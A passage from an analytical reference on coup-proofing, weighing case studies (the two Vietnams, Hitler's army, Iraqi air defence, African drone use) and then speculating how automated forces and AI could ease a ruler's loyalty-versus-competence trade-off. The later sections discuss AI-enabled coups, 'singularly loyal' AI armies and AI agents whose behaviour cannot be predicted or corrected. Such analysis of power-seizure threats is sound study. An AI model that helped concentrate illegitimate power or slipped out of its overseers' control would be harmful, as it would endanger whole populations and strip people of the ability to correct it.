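However, *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), which covers dictatorships with foreign sponsors from 1946 to 2010, did not find that American, French or British sponsorship helped them survive. A foreign ally may deter an invasion but be unable or unwilling to stop a coup.

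Powell tested whether a weak army also makes a ruler more cautious about starting conflicts, using pairs of countries from 1962 to 2000. He began with the theory of diversionary conflict, in which a leader starts a conflict abroad to protect himself at home. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of coup risk raised a country's likelihood of starting a militarised dispute, which may involve only a threat of force, by 72 percent. It raised the likelihood of starting a dispute that killed at least 1,000 people in battle by 150 percent.

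Counterbalancing weakened this link. Powell used Pilster and Böhmelt's effective number of forces, *N*, and on his estimates each extra point of coup risk changes the log odds of starting a dispute by

0.283 − 0.148*N*

With a single army, the effect is 0.135. It falls to zero when *N* is about 1.9, or roughly two equal forces. For violent international crises, it falls to zero when *N* is about three. Powell argues that a ruler with a parallel military has less need of a foreign conflict to keep him safe, and that his army is less able to fight one.

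This does not make coup-proofed states peaceful in general. In the same estimates, countries with a low risk of coups started more disputes when they had more forces, perhaps because countries with dangerous neighbours build several kinds of force. Having a weak army does not always restrain a ruler either. Gaddafi kept rotating his commanders while Libya was at war with Chad, and his officers had to improvise divisional commands in the field. The Libyans never managed a tactical counterattack.

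### North and South Vietnam

The two Vietnams are a useful test of whether a dangerous enemy is enough to make a regime build a good army. Both had authoritarian governments that interfered heavily in their armed forces, and they shared a language and much of their culture. The South had generous American support and, because it was fighting for its existence, strong reason to want competent officers. Yet Talmadge places the North's military practices close to the ideal for conventional war, alongside those of Israel and the United States, and finds the South's far worse.

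She attributes the difference to the risk of a coup, which she judges from the strength of a regime's political institutions and its history of civil-military relations, both of which an observer can see in advance. South Vietnam did badly on both. Paratroopers besieged President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace in November 1960, two of his own pilots bombed it in February 1962, and his generals overthrew and killed him in November 1963. Diem had good reason to worry about who commanded his troops, and he favoured Catholics and personal loyalists.

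The consequences were visible at the battle of Ap Bac in January 1963, when a South Vietnamese force with artillery, helicopters and armoured carriers attacked about 350 guerrillas and let most of them escape. A province chief loyal to Diem had his own troops on the field but refused to commit them when the American adviser urged an attack. Diem had also made clear to his commanders that he disliked heavy casualties, so they could protect their careers better by being cautious than by winning.

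In North Vietnam, the Communist Party had created the army and led it through the war against France. Its senior general, Vo Nguyen Giap, was one of the party's leaders. Officers who wanted power could seek it through the party, and a plotter would have had to defeat an organisation with members in every unit. The regime could therefore train its troops hard and let them rehearse large attacks. It also wanted a good army because it meant to conquer the South. Talmadge considers such a motive necessary because good training and careful selection of officers are expensive, and a safe state with no ambitions has little reason to pay for them.

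The worked model produces the same result. With an outside threat of 0.6, a ruler chooses full competence as long as the coup danger is at most 0.23. The coup danger was probably below such a limit in Hanoi and well above it in Saigon, although nobody can quantify either.

Talmadge's comparison also counts against the idea that politicians must stay out of military affairs. Samuel Huntington, whose 1957 book *The Soldier and the State* shaped the study of civil-military relations, thought that armies became professional when civilians left purely military matters to them. Talmadge finds it hard to name an autocracy that has done this. North Vietnam put political officers throughout its army without ruining it. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, a study of dictatorships from 1950 to 2010, finds that political officers are very good at detecting plots but of little help once a coup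 has begun. They can watch for plots without stopping a division from training, which may be why Narang and Talmadge found no significant effect of ideological education on defeat.

The North's victory in 1975 is weaker evidence than the difference in how the two armies worked, because by then American troops had left and Congress had cut aid to the South, while the North still had Soviet and Chinese support. The South had stopped a large Northern offensive in 1972 with the help of heavy American bombing. Talmadge presents the comparison as a "plausibility probe", a check on a theory before a fuller test.

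### Hitler's generals

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that some leaders secure political control without giving up military power. Nazi Germany is the obvious example. An essay in War on the Rocks, which cites Reiter and Jasen Castillo, describes Hitler's methods of controlling the army as relatively mild for most of his rule. He limited its ability to threaten him without doing too much harm to its fighting power, and German soldiers continued to train thoroughly.

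Several circumstances made this possible. Hitler inherited a skilled officer corps that badly wanted rearmament. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the army to 100,000 men, and rearmament brought officers new equipment and quick promotion. From 1934, every soldier swore an oath to Hitler personally, and he later made secret payments to senior commanders. The SS gave him a parallel military, but its combat divisions fought at the front alongside the army instead of staying near Berlin.

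These methods mostly affected officers' desire to remove him. Rotation, bans on exercises and divided command affect their ability to do so, and therefore also their ability to fight. Powell takes this distinction from the political scientist Peter Feaver and uses it to separate structural coup-proofing from coup-proofing with money. Powell had earlier found fewer coups where governments spent more per soldier. But he warns that autocrats often spend the money on keeping officers content, which does little for their skill. In Zimbabwe, officers' allowances made up nearly 70 percent of military spending.

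Hitler's solution was also less safe than it looked. In July 1944, a staff officer, Claus von Stauffenberg, planted a bomb at Hitler's headquarters. Hitler survived, partly by luck, and the plotters tried to seize Berlin using an existing plan for mobilising the home army against unrest. They were capable officers using their ordinary skills and authority, the threat that the guardianship dilemma would lead a ruler to fear.

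Japan had a well-trained army too, but its rival factions were more hostile to each other than Germany's. According to War on the Rocks, factional calculations after a coup attempt strongly influenced Japan's decision to expand its war in China in 1937. One faction feared that if it reduced the fighting there, its opponents would use the troops to attack the Soviet Union. Internal rivalries can therefore harm even an army that fights well, by influencing which wars its leaders choose.

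### Dividing forces by task

A state may keep several armed forces because it needs them for different jobs. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) calls this "differentiation" and distinguishes it from counterbalancing. India, for example, has many security forces but little risk of a coup. It needs tanks and artillery in case of war with Pakistan, and lighter, more mobile units against insurgents. A government that divides its forces for this purpose has no reason to stop them from training together or to give them incompetent commanders.

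Dworschak tested the distinction by studying defection, in which soldiers leave the army to join an uprising. Earlier researchers had found that counterbalanced armies suffer more defections, although one found the fewest at moderate levels of counterbalancing. Dworschak found that differentiation lowers the risk of defection. He reasons that soldiers dislike being on the losing side, and that a force trained and equipped for its task expects to win. His results concern loyalty during uprisings, so they support his claim about fighting power only indirectly. Researchers also cannot easily tell why a government divided its forces, and a country with a low risk of coups probably has other advantages.

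His main example is Tunisia under its first president, Habib Bourguiba. The army was well funded and had three well-trained brigades that could hold joint exercises, while the interior ministry had its own forces for controlling unrest. Soldiers resented being called in against uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but they obeyed. In 1987, however, Bourguiba's prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, a former general with a background in the security services, had doctors declare Bourguiba unfit and took his place. Ben Ali lost power in 2011 when the army sided with protesters, as Paine's model would predict for a competent army.

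Differentiation helps explain why statistical studies disagree. India would score high on Pilster and Böhmelt's index, although it divides its forces to fight better. Including such countries probably makes counterbalancing look less harmful than it is.

### A tendency with conditions

The exceptions show that rulers do not always have to choose between a loyal army and a competent one. Even so, coup-proofing has a strong tendency to weaken armies, especially where coups are a serious danger and the ruler protects himself by restricting what his army can do. North Vietnam and Nazi Germany avoided most of the loss of military effectiveness because their officers had reasons to support the regime and both regimes wanted to win wars. Saddam's late reforms suggest that even a heavily coup-proofed regime can recover some fighting power when it has to.

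War may also make the trade-off easier to avoid. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged wars between states, which they attribute to plotters losing many of their usual opportunities. But a ruler benefits only if he survives long enough and notices that the danger has fallen. A strong party or a tradition of obedience takes decades to build, so avoiding the trade-off is usually hardest for the rulers who would gain most from it.

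## What happened when earlier armies replaced soldiers with machines?

A ruler who has neither a strong party nor an obedient officer corps might hope to rely on machines instead. Earlier rulers could partly try this. In the twentieth century, armies put much of their infantry into armoured vehicles, and air defence came to depend on radar and missiles. Since 2011, many governments have bought armed drones. People crewed or steered nearly all of these machines, so none of them was an automated force, but they are the closest thing to a test of how coups and fighting power change when machines do more of an army's work.

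### Tanks and coups

*How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) found that coup attempts were less common in countries whose armies had more armoured vehicles per soldier. The study compared the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers in each country from 1979 to 2019 with coup attempts as Powell and Thyne define them. The data cover 6,153 country-years (one country in one year), of which 155, or 2.5 percent, had at least one coup attempt.

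The predicted yearly chance of a coup attempt was 3.5 percent for an army with no armoured vehicles and 1.8 percent for an army more mechanised than three quarters of the sample. That second level is about three vehicles per 100 soldiers, converted from the study's logarithmic scale. If these rates stayed constant for a decade, about 30 percent of the armies without armour and 17 percent of the mechanised ones would make at least one attempt. The predictions control for national income, population, military spending, type of government, armed conflict and mass protest. They use only 4,415 of the country-years, up to 2014, because the data on conflict and protest do not cover the whole period.

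Armour can help plotters carry out a coup. Tanks shelled Chile's presidential palace in 1973, and in Greece in 1967 they occupied the ministries without bloodshed because nobody had the means to resist. But armour could also make officers less inclined to plot. Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their soldiers "toys", meaning modern equipment that would keep them happy and busy. This probably isn't the main reason mechanised armies attempted fewer coups, because the difference remained when Choulis and colleagues controlled for military spending, whether in total or per soldier.

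They prefer an explanation based on what happens when a plot goes wrong. Plotters work in secret and cannot ask every brigade commander beforehand which side he will take, so they have to bluff undecided officers into going along. If they misjudge, units of the same army may start firing on one another, which many officers regard as the worst possible outcome. When both sides have tanks, such a fight kills more people and destroys more of the army and the city. An officer therefore has to be surer of his colleagues before he acts, but secrecy prevents him from becoming sure.

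Armour also makes it harder for plotters to surprise the government or to bluff. Tank units need a lot of space, so they are usually based outside the capital, and a column on the road gives the government warning. In Turkey in 2016, armoured vehicles in Istanbul alerted the government's supporters, and civilians blocked the gates of some bases to keep the tanks in. Infantry can move more quietly. In the Japanese coup attempt of February 1936, for example, the government still did not know about the coup two hours after it began. Senior officers also know roughly how many armoured vehicles each unit has, so a weak faction has trouble passing itself off as a strong one. Quinlivan similarly argues that expertise lets officers see how large a plot would have to be.

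The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the correlation, because the study did not measure what plotters feared. If armour deterred only the weakest plots, the remaining ones should succeed more often, but the study found that mechanisation made no difference to whether an attempt succeeded. Armour may also make each attempt harder, which could cancel out the first effect, but this is a guess.

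Armies mechanise slowly, so Choulis and colleagues mostly compared countries instead of following each one over time. Some lasting difference between countries, such as stronger institutions, could therefore explain part of the result. They tested many other explanations, including colonial history, counterbalancing, foreign rivalries and the possibility that coups affect mechanisation, and the result held each time.

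Mechanisation adds little to forecasts, however. When Choulis and colleagues tested their model on data they had held back, it ranked a country-year with a coup attempt above one without about 82.2 percent of the time. Without mechanisation, the figure was 81.7 percent, and the simpler model did better in three of the ten test runs. Armour may well reduce the danger of a coup, but the number of tanks an army has is, by itself, a poor guide to that danger.

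### If the tanks had no crews

Much of this deterrent depends on tanks having crews. Officers dread a fight within the army partly because their comrades would die in it. If both sides sent machines without crews, a failed coup would destroy a lot of equipment but kill fewer soldiers, and plotters might accept a bigger risk. Some of the deterrent would remain, because the fighting could still kill civilians and would leave the country with fewer weapons against a foreign enemy.

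Civilians who stand in front of a tank also rely on its crew, because a driver may refuse to run them over. In Moscow in August 1991, people built barricades against the coup plotters' tank columns, and the plotters gave up because a bloody fight was becoming more likely. A driverless vehicle stops only if its software or a supervisor stops it.

Large uncrewed vehicles would be as easy to see on the road as crewed ones. But a plotter who gained control of machines already in the capital would not have to bring in a column. Other officers could still count the machines but might not know who controlled them, so a small faction could bluff more easily. For these reasons, it would be a mistake to extend the trend that Choulis and colleagues found to armies without crews. Even the most mechanised armies in their data had large numbers of soldiers, any of whom could refuse to take part in a coup.

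### Air defence in North Vietnam and Iraq

Fewer coups would be of limited use to a ruler whose machines could not win battles. Air defence relies heavily on technology, so it is a good test of how much equipment can do for a badly run force. *Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World* (Biddle and Zirkle, 1996) compares North Vietnam's defence against American bombing with Iraq's air defence in the 1991 Gulf War.

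Iraq had a more modern air defence system than North Vietnam. French contractors had used computers to connect its radars, missiles, guns and fighters to a control centre in Baghdad. Yet the US-led coalition broke up much of this network within days and lost only about 40 aircraft to Iraqi fire in roughly 100,000 flights. North Vietnam, with older Soviet missiles, shot down 15 B-52 heavy bombers during eleven days of raids on Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972.

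Biddle and Zirkle attribute much of the difference to relations between the rulers and their officers. Before an air defense force can stop a bomber, radar operators have to find it, a controller has to decide it is hostile, and someone has to choose whether a missile battery or a fighter will attack it. They may have only a few minutes to do this while the enemy jams their radar. Better equipment speeds up each step only if the people at each post share what they know and are allowed to act on it.

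A ruler who fears his officers restricts them, as Saddam Hussein did during the war with Iran. He had reason to watch his pilots especially, since an aircraft can reach a palace in minutes. A network that sends decisions through one centre suits such a ruler because he can supervise it, but it also gives the enemy an obvious target. When the coalition cut Iraqi crews off from the centre in 1991, they had to fight on their own, which they were poorly prepared to do.

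North Vietnamese crews moved their launchers between sites and switched their radars on only briefly, so that American missiles could not home in on them. They did this under close political control. *Vietnamese Defense against Aerial Attack*, a 1996 symposium paper, describes how the revolutionaries put the political side of the war above the military side. But the ruling party did not need to keep its crews apart or leave them untrained to feel safe from them.

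The comparison has weaknesses. The 1991 coalition had stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and far better ways of attacking radars than the United States had in Vietnam. North Vietnam also had years to learn, with Soviet and Chinese help, while Iraq had about six weeks. Iraq would probably have lost control of its skies even if Saddam had trusted every officer. A more reasonable conclusion is that his distrust wasted part of the air defences he had bought.

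Research on ground forces supports the same conclusion. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that the Gulf War was so one-sided because the coalition's technology and Iraq's shortcomings each made the other matter more. He rejects the usual explanations, which credit one or the other alone. Iraqi units that failed to dig in properly or post sentries gave the coalition's weapons easy targets, and such mistakes did more harm against those weapons than they would have against older ones. A RAND study for the US Army found that rigid command, unsuitable tactics, poor training and weak support are common in developing countries, so many states must change how their forces work before new hardware will help them much.

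Advanced equipment therefore tends to widen the gap between armies that can use it well and armies that cannot, and coup-proofed armies usually cannot. However, the machines of 1991 needed skilled people to get results, so this precedent would be less relevant to machines that could do some of the skilled work themselves.

### Armour against insurgents

Machines can also make an army worse at some kinds of war, even when its soldiers know how to use them. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that great powers defeated the insurgents in 81 percent of their wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. For other states, the figure fell from 80 to 33 percent.

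Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation for most of this decline. Nineteenth-century armies took food, water and fodder from the people around them, often by force. Through this constant contact, they learned who held power locally, who resented whom and who might inform on the rebels. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from far away and lives on large, isolated bases. Many of its soldiers are busy driving or repairing vehicles, so it has fewer to send out on foot. It therefore learns less about the population, a problem Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation". Troops who cannot tell insurgents from bystanders punish both, and some bystanders then decide they would be safer with the insurgents.

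Lyall and Wilson compared the number of soldiers per vehicle in 167 wars against insurgents after 1917. After controlling for foreign help to the insurgents, foreign occupation and other factors, they estimated that the most mechanised quarter of armies were about 50 percent less likely to win than the least mechanised quarter. The estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 7 to 89 percent. The pattern was similar for helicopters. In wars after 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 out of 32, while the others won 41 out of 103.

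To see how armour might cause these defeats, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanised in the US Army, with a tank or other armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers. The 101st Air Assault Division had one vehicle, usually an unarmoured Humvee, for every 68. The 101st had 20,000 soldiers and sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot and some of them with Iraqi forces. The task force that included the 4th had 35,000 soldiers but averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles, which was less than half as many per soldier. An officer from the 101st said that nobody could make real contact with people while driving at 20 or 30 miles an hour.

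Lyall and Wilson call this comparison suggestive. The 4th also had to control Tikrit, Saddam's home area, and the two divisions' commanders had different ideas about how to deal with insurgents. The interviews and survey covered only 25 soldiers and marines. Work by Van Wie and Jacob Walden on American and British units in Iraq suggests that both the number of vehicles and the way commanders use their forces matter.

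Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016. This weakens the case for information starvation, because mechanised armies that cannot tell insurgents from civilians might be expected to kill more civilians. It does not rule it out, since armies can also punish the wrong people by arresting them or searching their homes.

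Choulis and colleagues conclude that a government that mechanises its army shifts its risk from coups to insurgencies. A university summary of their work, *Increased army mechanization reduces the risk of a coup d'état* (2022), adds that insurgencies are less frequent than coups and succeed less often. A ruler might therefore prefer this, but people in the provinces would suffer much of the harm.

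An automated force would have even fewer soldiers who talked to local people. Lyall and Wilson thought no technology could replace what a foot patrol learns. Drones can watch a district for hours and record who visits whom, which no army could do cheaply in 2003. But their cameras cannot easily show why people support the rebels or whom they would rather obey.

### Who buys armed drones

Drones may also appeal to rulers who fear that their soldiers will disobey them. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, point out that autocrats have often failed to crush protests because large numbers of soldiers refused to fire on their fellow citizens. Far fewer operators can fly drones from a central site, watched by the people most loyal to the regime. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, predicted in 2015 that authoritarian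 regimes, because they distrust people, would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected drones to matter little in wars between states. The war in Ukraine has since disproved that forecast, but their argument about repression does not depend on it. Although they were not writing about coups, a ruler who fears one has a similar problem. Such a ruler might be able to staff a drone unit from a community of trust that is too small to fill an army.

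Fear of coups does not explain well which countries develop armed drones. If it were the main motive, the rulers with most to fear from their officers would be the most likely to develop them. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, found that democracies and autocracies were both more likely to do so than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. Yet democracies have fewer coup attempts than autocracies, and Choulis and colleagues found no significant difference between autocracies and mixed regimes. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies want drones for different reasons. They also found that countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, and that technical capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated ones.

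Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied the period from 1994 to 2019 and found that type of government made no significant difference to whether countries sought or obtained armed drones before 2011. After that, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both, which the study attributes to China's entry into the export market. Their earlier article, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, counts 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of them bought from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies at the time. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones.

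Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese drones after the United States turned them down. American rules would have forbidden them to use the drones for unlawful force against their own people, and China attached fewer conditions. These governments clearly wanted armed drones, but it is much less clear that distrust of their armies was the reason. Classifying a government as a "non-democracy" doesn't show whether it distrusts its army, because the category includes both secure party states and regimes led by a general who took power last year.

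No study appears to have tested whether armed drones make coups more or less likely, or whether rulers who fear their officers buy more drones. The evidence so far consists of individual cases, and most of the recent ones are African.

### Drones in the hands of weak governments

At least 31 African countries have acquired military drones, according to *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (Allen, 2025), an analysis for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies. In 2024, there were 484 drone strikes in 13 African countries, and 84 percent of the strikes were in Sudan and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In both places, Allen writes, Turkish drones helped "weakened military governments" hold or retake territory.

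Drones can make up for some of an army's weaknesses. In Ethiopia, they helped government forces drive back Tigrayan rebels who had come within 200 kilometres of the capital. The rebels had no drones and little air defence, and they were moving in the open along long supply lines. Drones have been less useful against guerrillas who scatter and hide among civilians, much as Lyall and Wilson's account of tanks would suggest. In Somalia, militants adapted to American and Turkish strikes by spreading out and attacking places the government had too few troops to hold. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* concludes that drones have not dramatically shifted the balance for African armies.

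These cases show less about coups. Soldiers had seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Sudan before the surge in drone strikes there, so the drones belonged to armies that already ruled. Military rulers have reason to fear other officers, but the strikes in Allen's figures were part of wars against rebels and rival forces. Small Wars Journal's *Ten African Security Trends from 2025 in Graphics* (2026) lists both the spread of drones and armies "emboldened to seize and consolidate power", but their happening together is weak evidence that either caused the other.

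Niger shows that a government can own combat drones and still be overthrown. It had acquired Turkish TB2s before its presidential guard removed Mohamed Bazoum from power in July 2023. The guard was already with the president, and drones built to strike convoys in the desert were of little use against it. TB2s also require ground stations and months of training, so the government still had to trust the people who operated them.

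Horowitz and colleagues report that Turkey used armed drones against Kurdish militants at home, that Iraq used them against Islamic State, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE carried out deadly drone attacks in Libya and Yemen. The two Gulf monarchies have good reason to prefer weapons that need few soldiers, because the communities their ruling families trust are small. But they used these drones in wars abroad, so their experience is weak evidence about whether drones protect a ruling family from its own officers.

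Sudan's war shows what can happen when rival forces both have drones. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of militias that President Omar al-Bashir had built up partly to protect himself from the army. In 2019, the RSF joined the army in removing him, and in 2023 the two went to war. The army began with the advantage in the air and has carried out more than 90 percent of the recorded drone strikes. The RSF had no air force, but it acquired Chinese and Serbian drones, some through the UAE. In July 2024, a drone attack on a cadets' graduation ceremony nearly killed the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan.

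## Which parts of the trade-off could automation remove?

The drones in Niger and Sudan needed crews, so a government that distrusted its soldiers still had to find pilots it could trust. Machines that needed far fewer people might spare a ruler this problem. Nobody has an army of them, so any claim about their effects is conjecture. But research on human armies shows what problems coup-proofing causes, which of them such machines could reduce, and how much automation each reduction would take.

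### The case for removal

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) warned that dictators could use emotionless robots against their own people "without fear their troops would turn on them". The political scientist Heather Roff made a fuller argument in 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. She began with a theory associated with Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps them in office. A ruler who governs by force has to use money, status or favours to keep his enforcers content. Autonomous weapons need no such rewards, so Roff argues that a ruler with enough of them could frighten his coalition instead of rewarding it.

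Roff considers the objection that rulers would still need a bureaucracy, whose members also want something in return. She accepts this but replies that all earlier systems of repression depended on human beings, who are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", so the past may be a poor guide. Her reply works better for coups than for government in general, because civilian officials such as tax collectors can obstruct a ruler but can't overthrow him by force.

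Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument furthest in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts and controls robots able to replace soldiers completely, which was far beyond the technology of the time. These systems could be "singularly loyal" to one person, who would then need no human soldiers to seize power and could eventually replace even his own supporters. They define a coup more broadly than Powell and Thyne, including cases where a head of state abolishes the limits on his own power. They also argue that such a coup would not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have succeeded when other forces stayed out. A fairly small automated guard might also be enough to protect a ruler from the first units to rebel.

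MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe how a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal over time. Human supporters can change their minds, as many Syrian Alawites apparently did before 2024, but a regime could save a copy of a loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that automated armies could make coups more likely, because someone other than the regime might take control of them.

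These authors write mainly about repression and seizures of power. The claim that automated forces would free a coup-proofed army to fight well abroad is this reference's own inference, not theirs. If rulers weaken their armies because soldiers might turn on them, a ruler whose machines could not turn on him would have less reason to weaken his forces. In the worked model of the guardianship dilemma, this corresponds to a lower coup danger, *b*, which leads the ruler to choose a more competent army.

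Paine emphasises the danger that officers will stand aside during an uprising because their careers would survive it. Automation might also remove this danger, since autonomous units have no careers to protect, but the people who maintain them do and could have the same reason to stand aside.

How much of this would work depends on the degree of automation. The entries below are conjecture and assume that the machines function as intended.

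| Cost of coup-proofing | Advisory software | Remotely operated weapons | Supervised autonomy | Autonomous units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted groups are too small to staff the forces | No help | Little help if each machine needs an operator | Large help if one operator can run many machines | Only controllers need to be trustworthy |
| Loyalty promotion wastes talent | Better plans for mediocre commanders | Little further help, as pilots need skill | Fewer posts that need skill | Matters mainly for controllers |
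| Officer rotation breaks up teams | Plans and records outlast commanders | Machines can change hands, but crews still lose their commander | New supervisors inherit machines that behave the same way | No reason to rotate for fear of a following within the unit |
| Limits on exercises and contact keep units from cooperating | Records of plans and messages make some limits unnecessary | Records of every flight and shot make more of them unnecessary | Software can do part of the co-ordination | Units may not need joint exercises |
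| The best weapons stay near the palace | No help | Some help if software locks are reliable | The same | Large help if the locks are reliable |

### How many people would a ruler have to trust?

Quinlivan calculated whether a trusted minority could control a whole population alone. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, but a government facing internal conflict may need as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000, as in Northern Ireland. Men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 percent of the Syrian population, and Alawites made up 12 percent. If the Alawites had the same age structure and all their men in this age group served, they could supply 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. Adding men in their forties raises the figure to 18.4, so Hafez al-Asad could not have reached 20 without arming people outside his own Alawite community.

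To extend this calculation to machines, suppose that each machine replaces one soldier, that one operator runs *k* machines and that each machine needs *m* maintainers. The number of trusted people needed per 1,000 inhabitants is then

20 × (1/*k* + *m*)

If each operator runs ten machines and each machine takes up a tenth of a maintainer's time, the answer is 4. Asad would have needed about 29 percent of Alawite men aged 20 to 39, which is a lot but not impossible. The values of *k* and *m* are assumptions, and the result changes considerably with them:

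| Machines per operator, *k* | Maintainers per machine, *m* | Trusted people needed per 1,000 inhabitants | Smallest group that could supply them, as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | None | 20 | 17.5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 22 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 12 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.9% |

The last column uses Syria's age structure and assumes that every man in the group aged 20 to 39 serves.

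Remote operation with one operator per machine requires slightly more people than before, so a ruler who wants to rely on fewer people needs at least supervised autonomy. Its returns diminish, however, and raising the number of machines per operator from 10 to 100 saves fewer than 2 people per 1,000, because nearly all the remaining people are maintainers. Beyond that point, a ruler would gain more from improving the machines' reliability than their autonomy.

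A smaller community of trust would need far more automation. By the same method, Saddam Hussein's tribe, about 0.1 percent of Iraqis, could supply only 0.139 men per 1,000 inhabitants. The force would need about 144 machines for each man, counting both operators and maintainers. If half the men operated machines and half maintained them, each man would have to operate or maintain 288. The Saudi royal family, whose share of its country's population is about twice the tribe's, would need about 69 machines per man. Automation could therefore let a large minority do without outsiders long before it let a family do so.

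These ratios apply to internal control rather than war. In war, the size of army a country needs depends on its enemy, and the enemy will destroy machines and jam their radio links. Each operator would then probably control fewer machines, and maintenance would probably increase. With ten machines per operator and one maintainer for every ten machines, 2,000 people could replace a division's 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers, but only if each machine could do everything a soldier did. Those 2,000 could come from a community of about 14,400, instead of the 70,000 or more that Quinlivan calculated.

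That is a large assumption even for internal control. Quinlivan points out that only police in daily contact with the public can recognise when unrest is turning into an insurrection. A ruler who replaced them with machines might have enough force to put down a revolt but learn of it too late.

### Supervising and binding the people who remain

Remote operation might make personnel easier to control even where it does not reduce their number. A reader's comment under Roff's post on Duck of Minerva gives the example of riot-control robots with remote human supervisors. The government could gather these unarmed operators in a few places, where a handful of armed loyalists could watch many of them. Unlike rebellious infantry, who keep their rifles, drone operators would have no weapons once they left their consoles. This would make remote operation useful to a ruler who fears a coup well before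 machines can work alone, although the loyalists would have to notice a rebellion before the operators used the machines in it.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sees danger in replacing human soldiers with drones. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million-drone army* (2026) reports his argument that soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, while one leader could theoretically command millions of drones that would not refuse. His main worry, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". This concentration of control would also make such a force attractive to a ruler, as long as he held that control himself.

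A ruler could pay a small staff generously, if he had enough money left after paying for the machines. But he might lose another means of keeping people loyal. Quinlivan argues that Iraq's security services stayed loyal partly because their part in the regime's crimes left them nowhere to go. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. Remote operators whose victims never saw them might expect to escape such revenge, and would then have less reason to defend the ruler to the end.

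### Skill without ambition

In Egorov and Sonin's model, rewards tempt an able vizier to join a plot that is likely to succeed. Those rewards would not tempt software that plans artillery attacks well, so a ruler could want the best available software even if he feared the best available generals.

Even software that only gives advice would ease the trade-off a little. A ruler could put a mediocre cousin in command and give him a planning system that did much of the work of a good staff. The cousin would still have to recognise bad advice and persuade other officers to follow good advice. The same system could also help any officer with access to it plan a coup.

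More automation might ease the conflict over training. If software co-ordinated the units, developers could improve it in simulations, without moving armoured divisions or training colonels to lead several units at once. This would require at least supervised autonomy, and human commanders would still need practice unless the units were autonomous. It also assumes that simulations are realistic enough to prepare the software for war.

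Machines' lack of ambition also has a disadvantage for rulers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because a regime can neither threaten an AI agent into compliance nor give it a reason to support the regime. Its behaviour may also develop in ways nobody can predict or correct. This is a serious objection to forces that depend on general-purpose AI agents. It is much less relevant to a drone that steers itself over the last stretch of its flight, which needs reliable engineering rather than political commitment. Rulers would control AI through training and restrictions on what it can do, so being unable to punish it matters mainly if those methods fail.

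Developers could also deliberately train AI to refuse some of a ruler's orders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, notes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation. It asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The document states what the developer intends and does not prove how a model will behave, but it shows that whoever trains a system chooses whether to make it obey a ruler. An autocrat who bought such a model to avoid disobedience might still face some.

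A ruler could train his own model or find a more accommodating supplier, but either might be less capable. He might then have to choose between ability and loyalty in his engineers, as he once did with his officers. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) discusses a similar problem in relations between states and the private experts who develop military AI.

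Even a perfectly obedient machine needs a rule for whom to obey. Forethought points out that it is hard to specify what AI should do when different authorities disagree. For example, if Asad's forces had answered only to him when he fell ill in 1983, they might have been leaderless while he was in hospital. Naming a deputy who could command them would have given him a new person to fear.

### Commanders without a following

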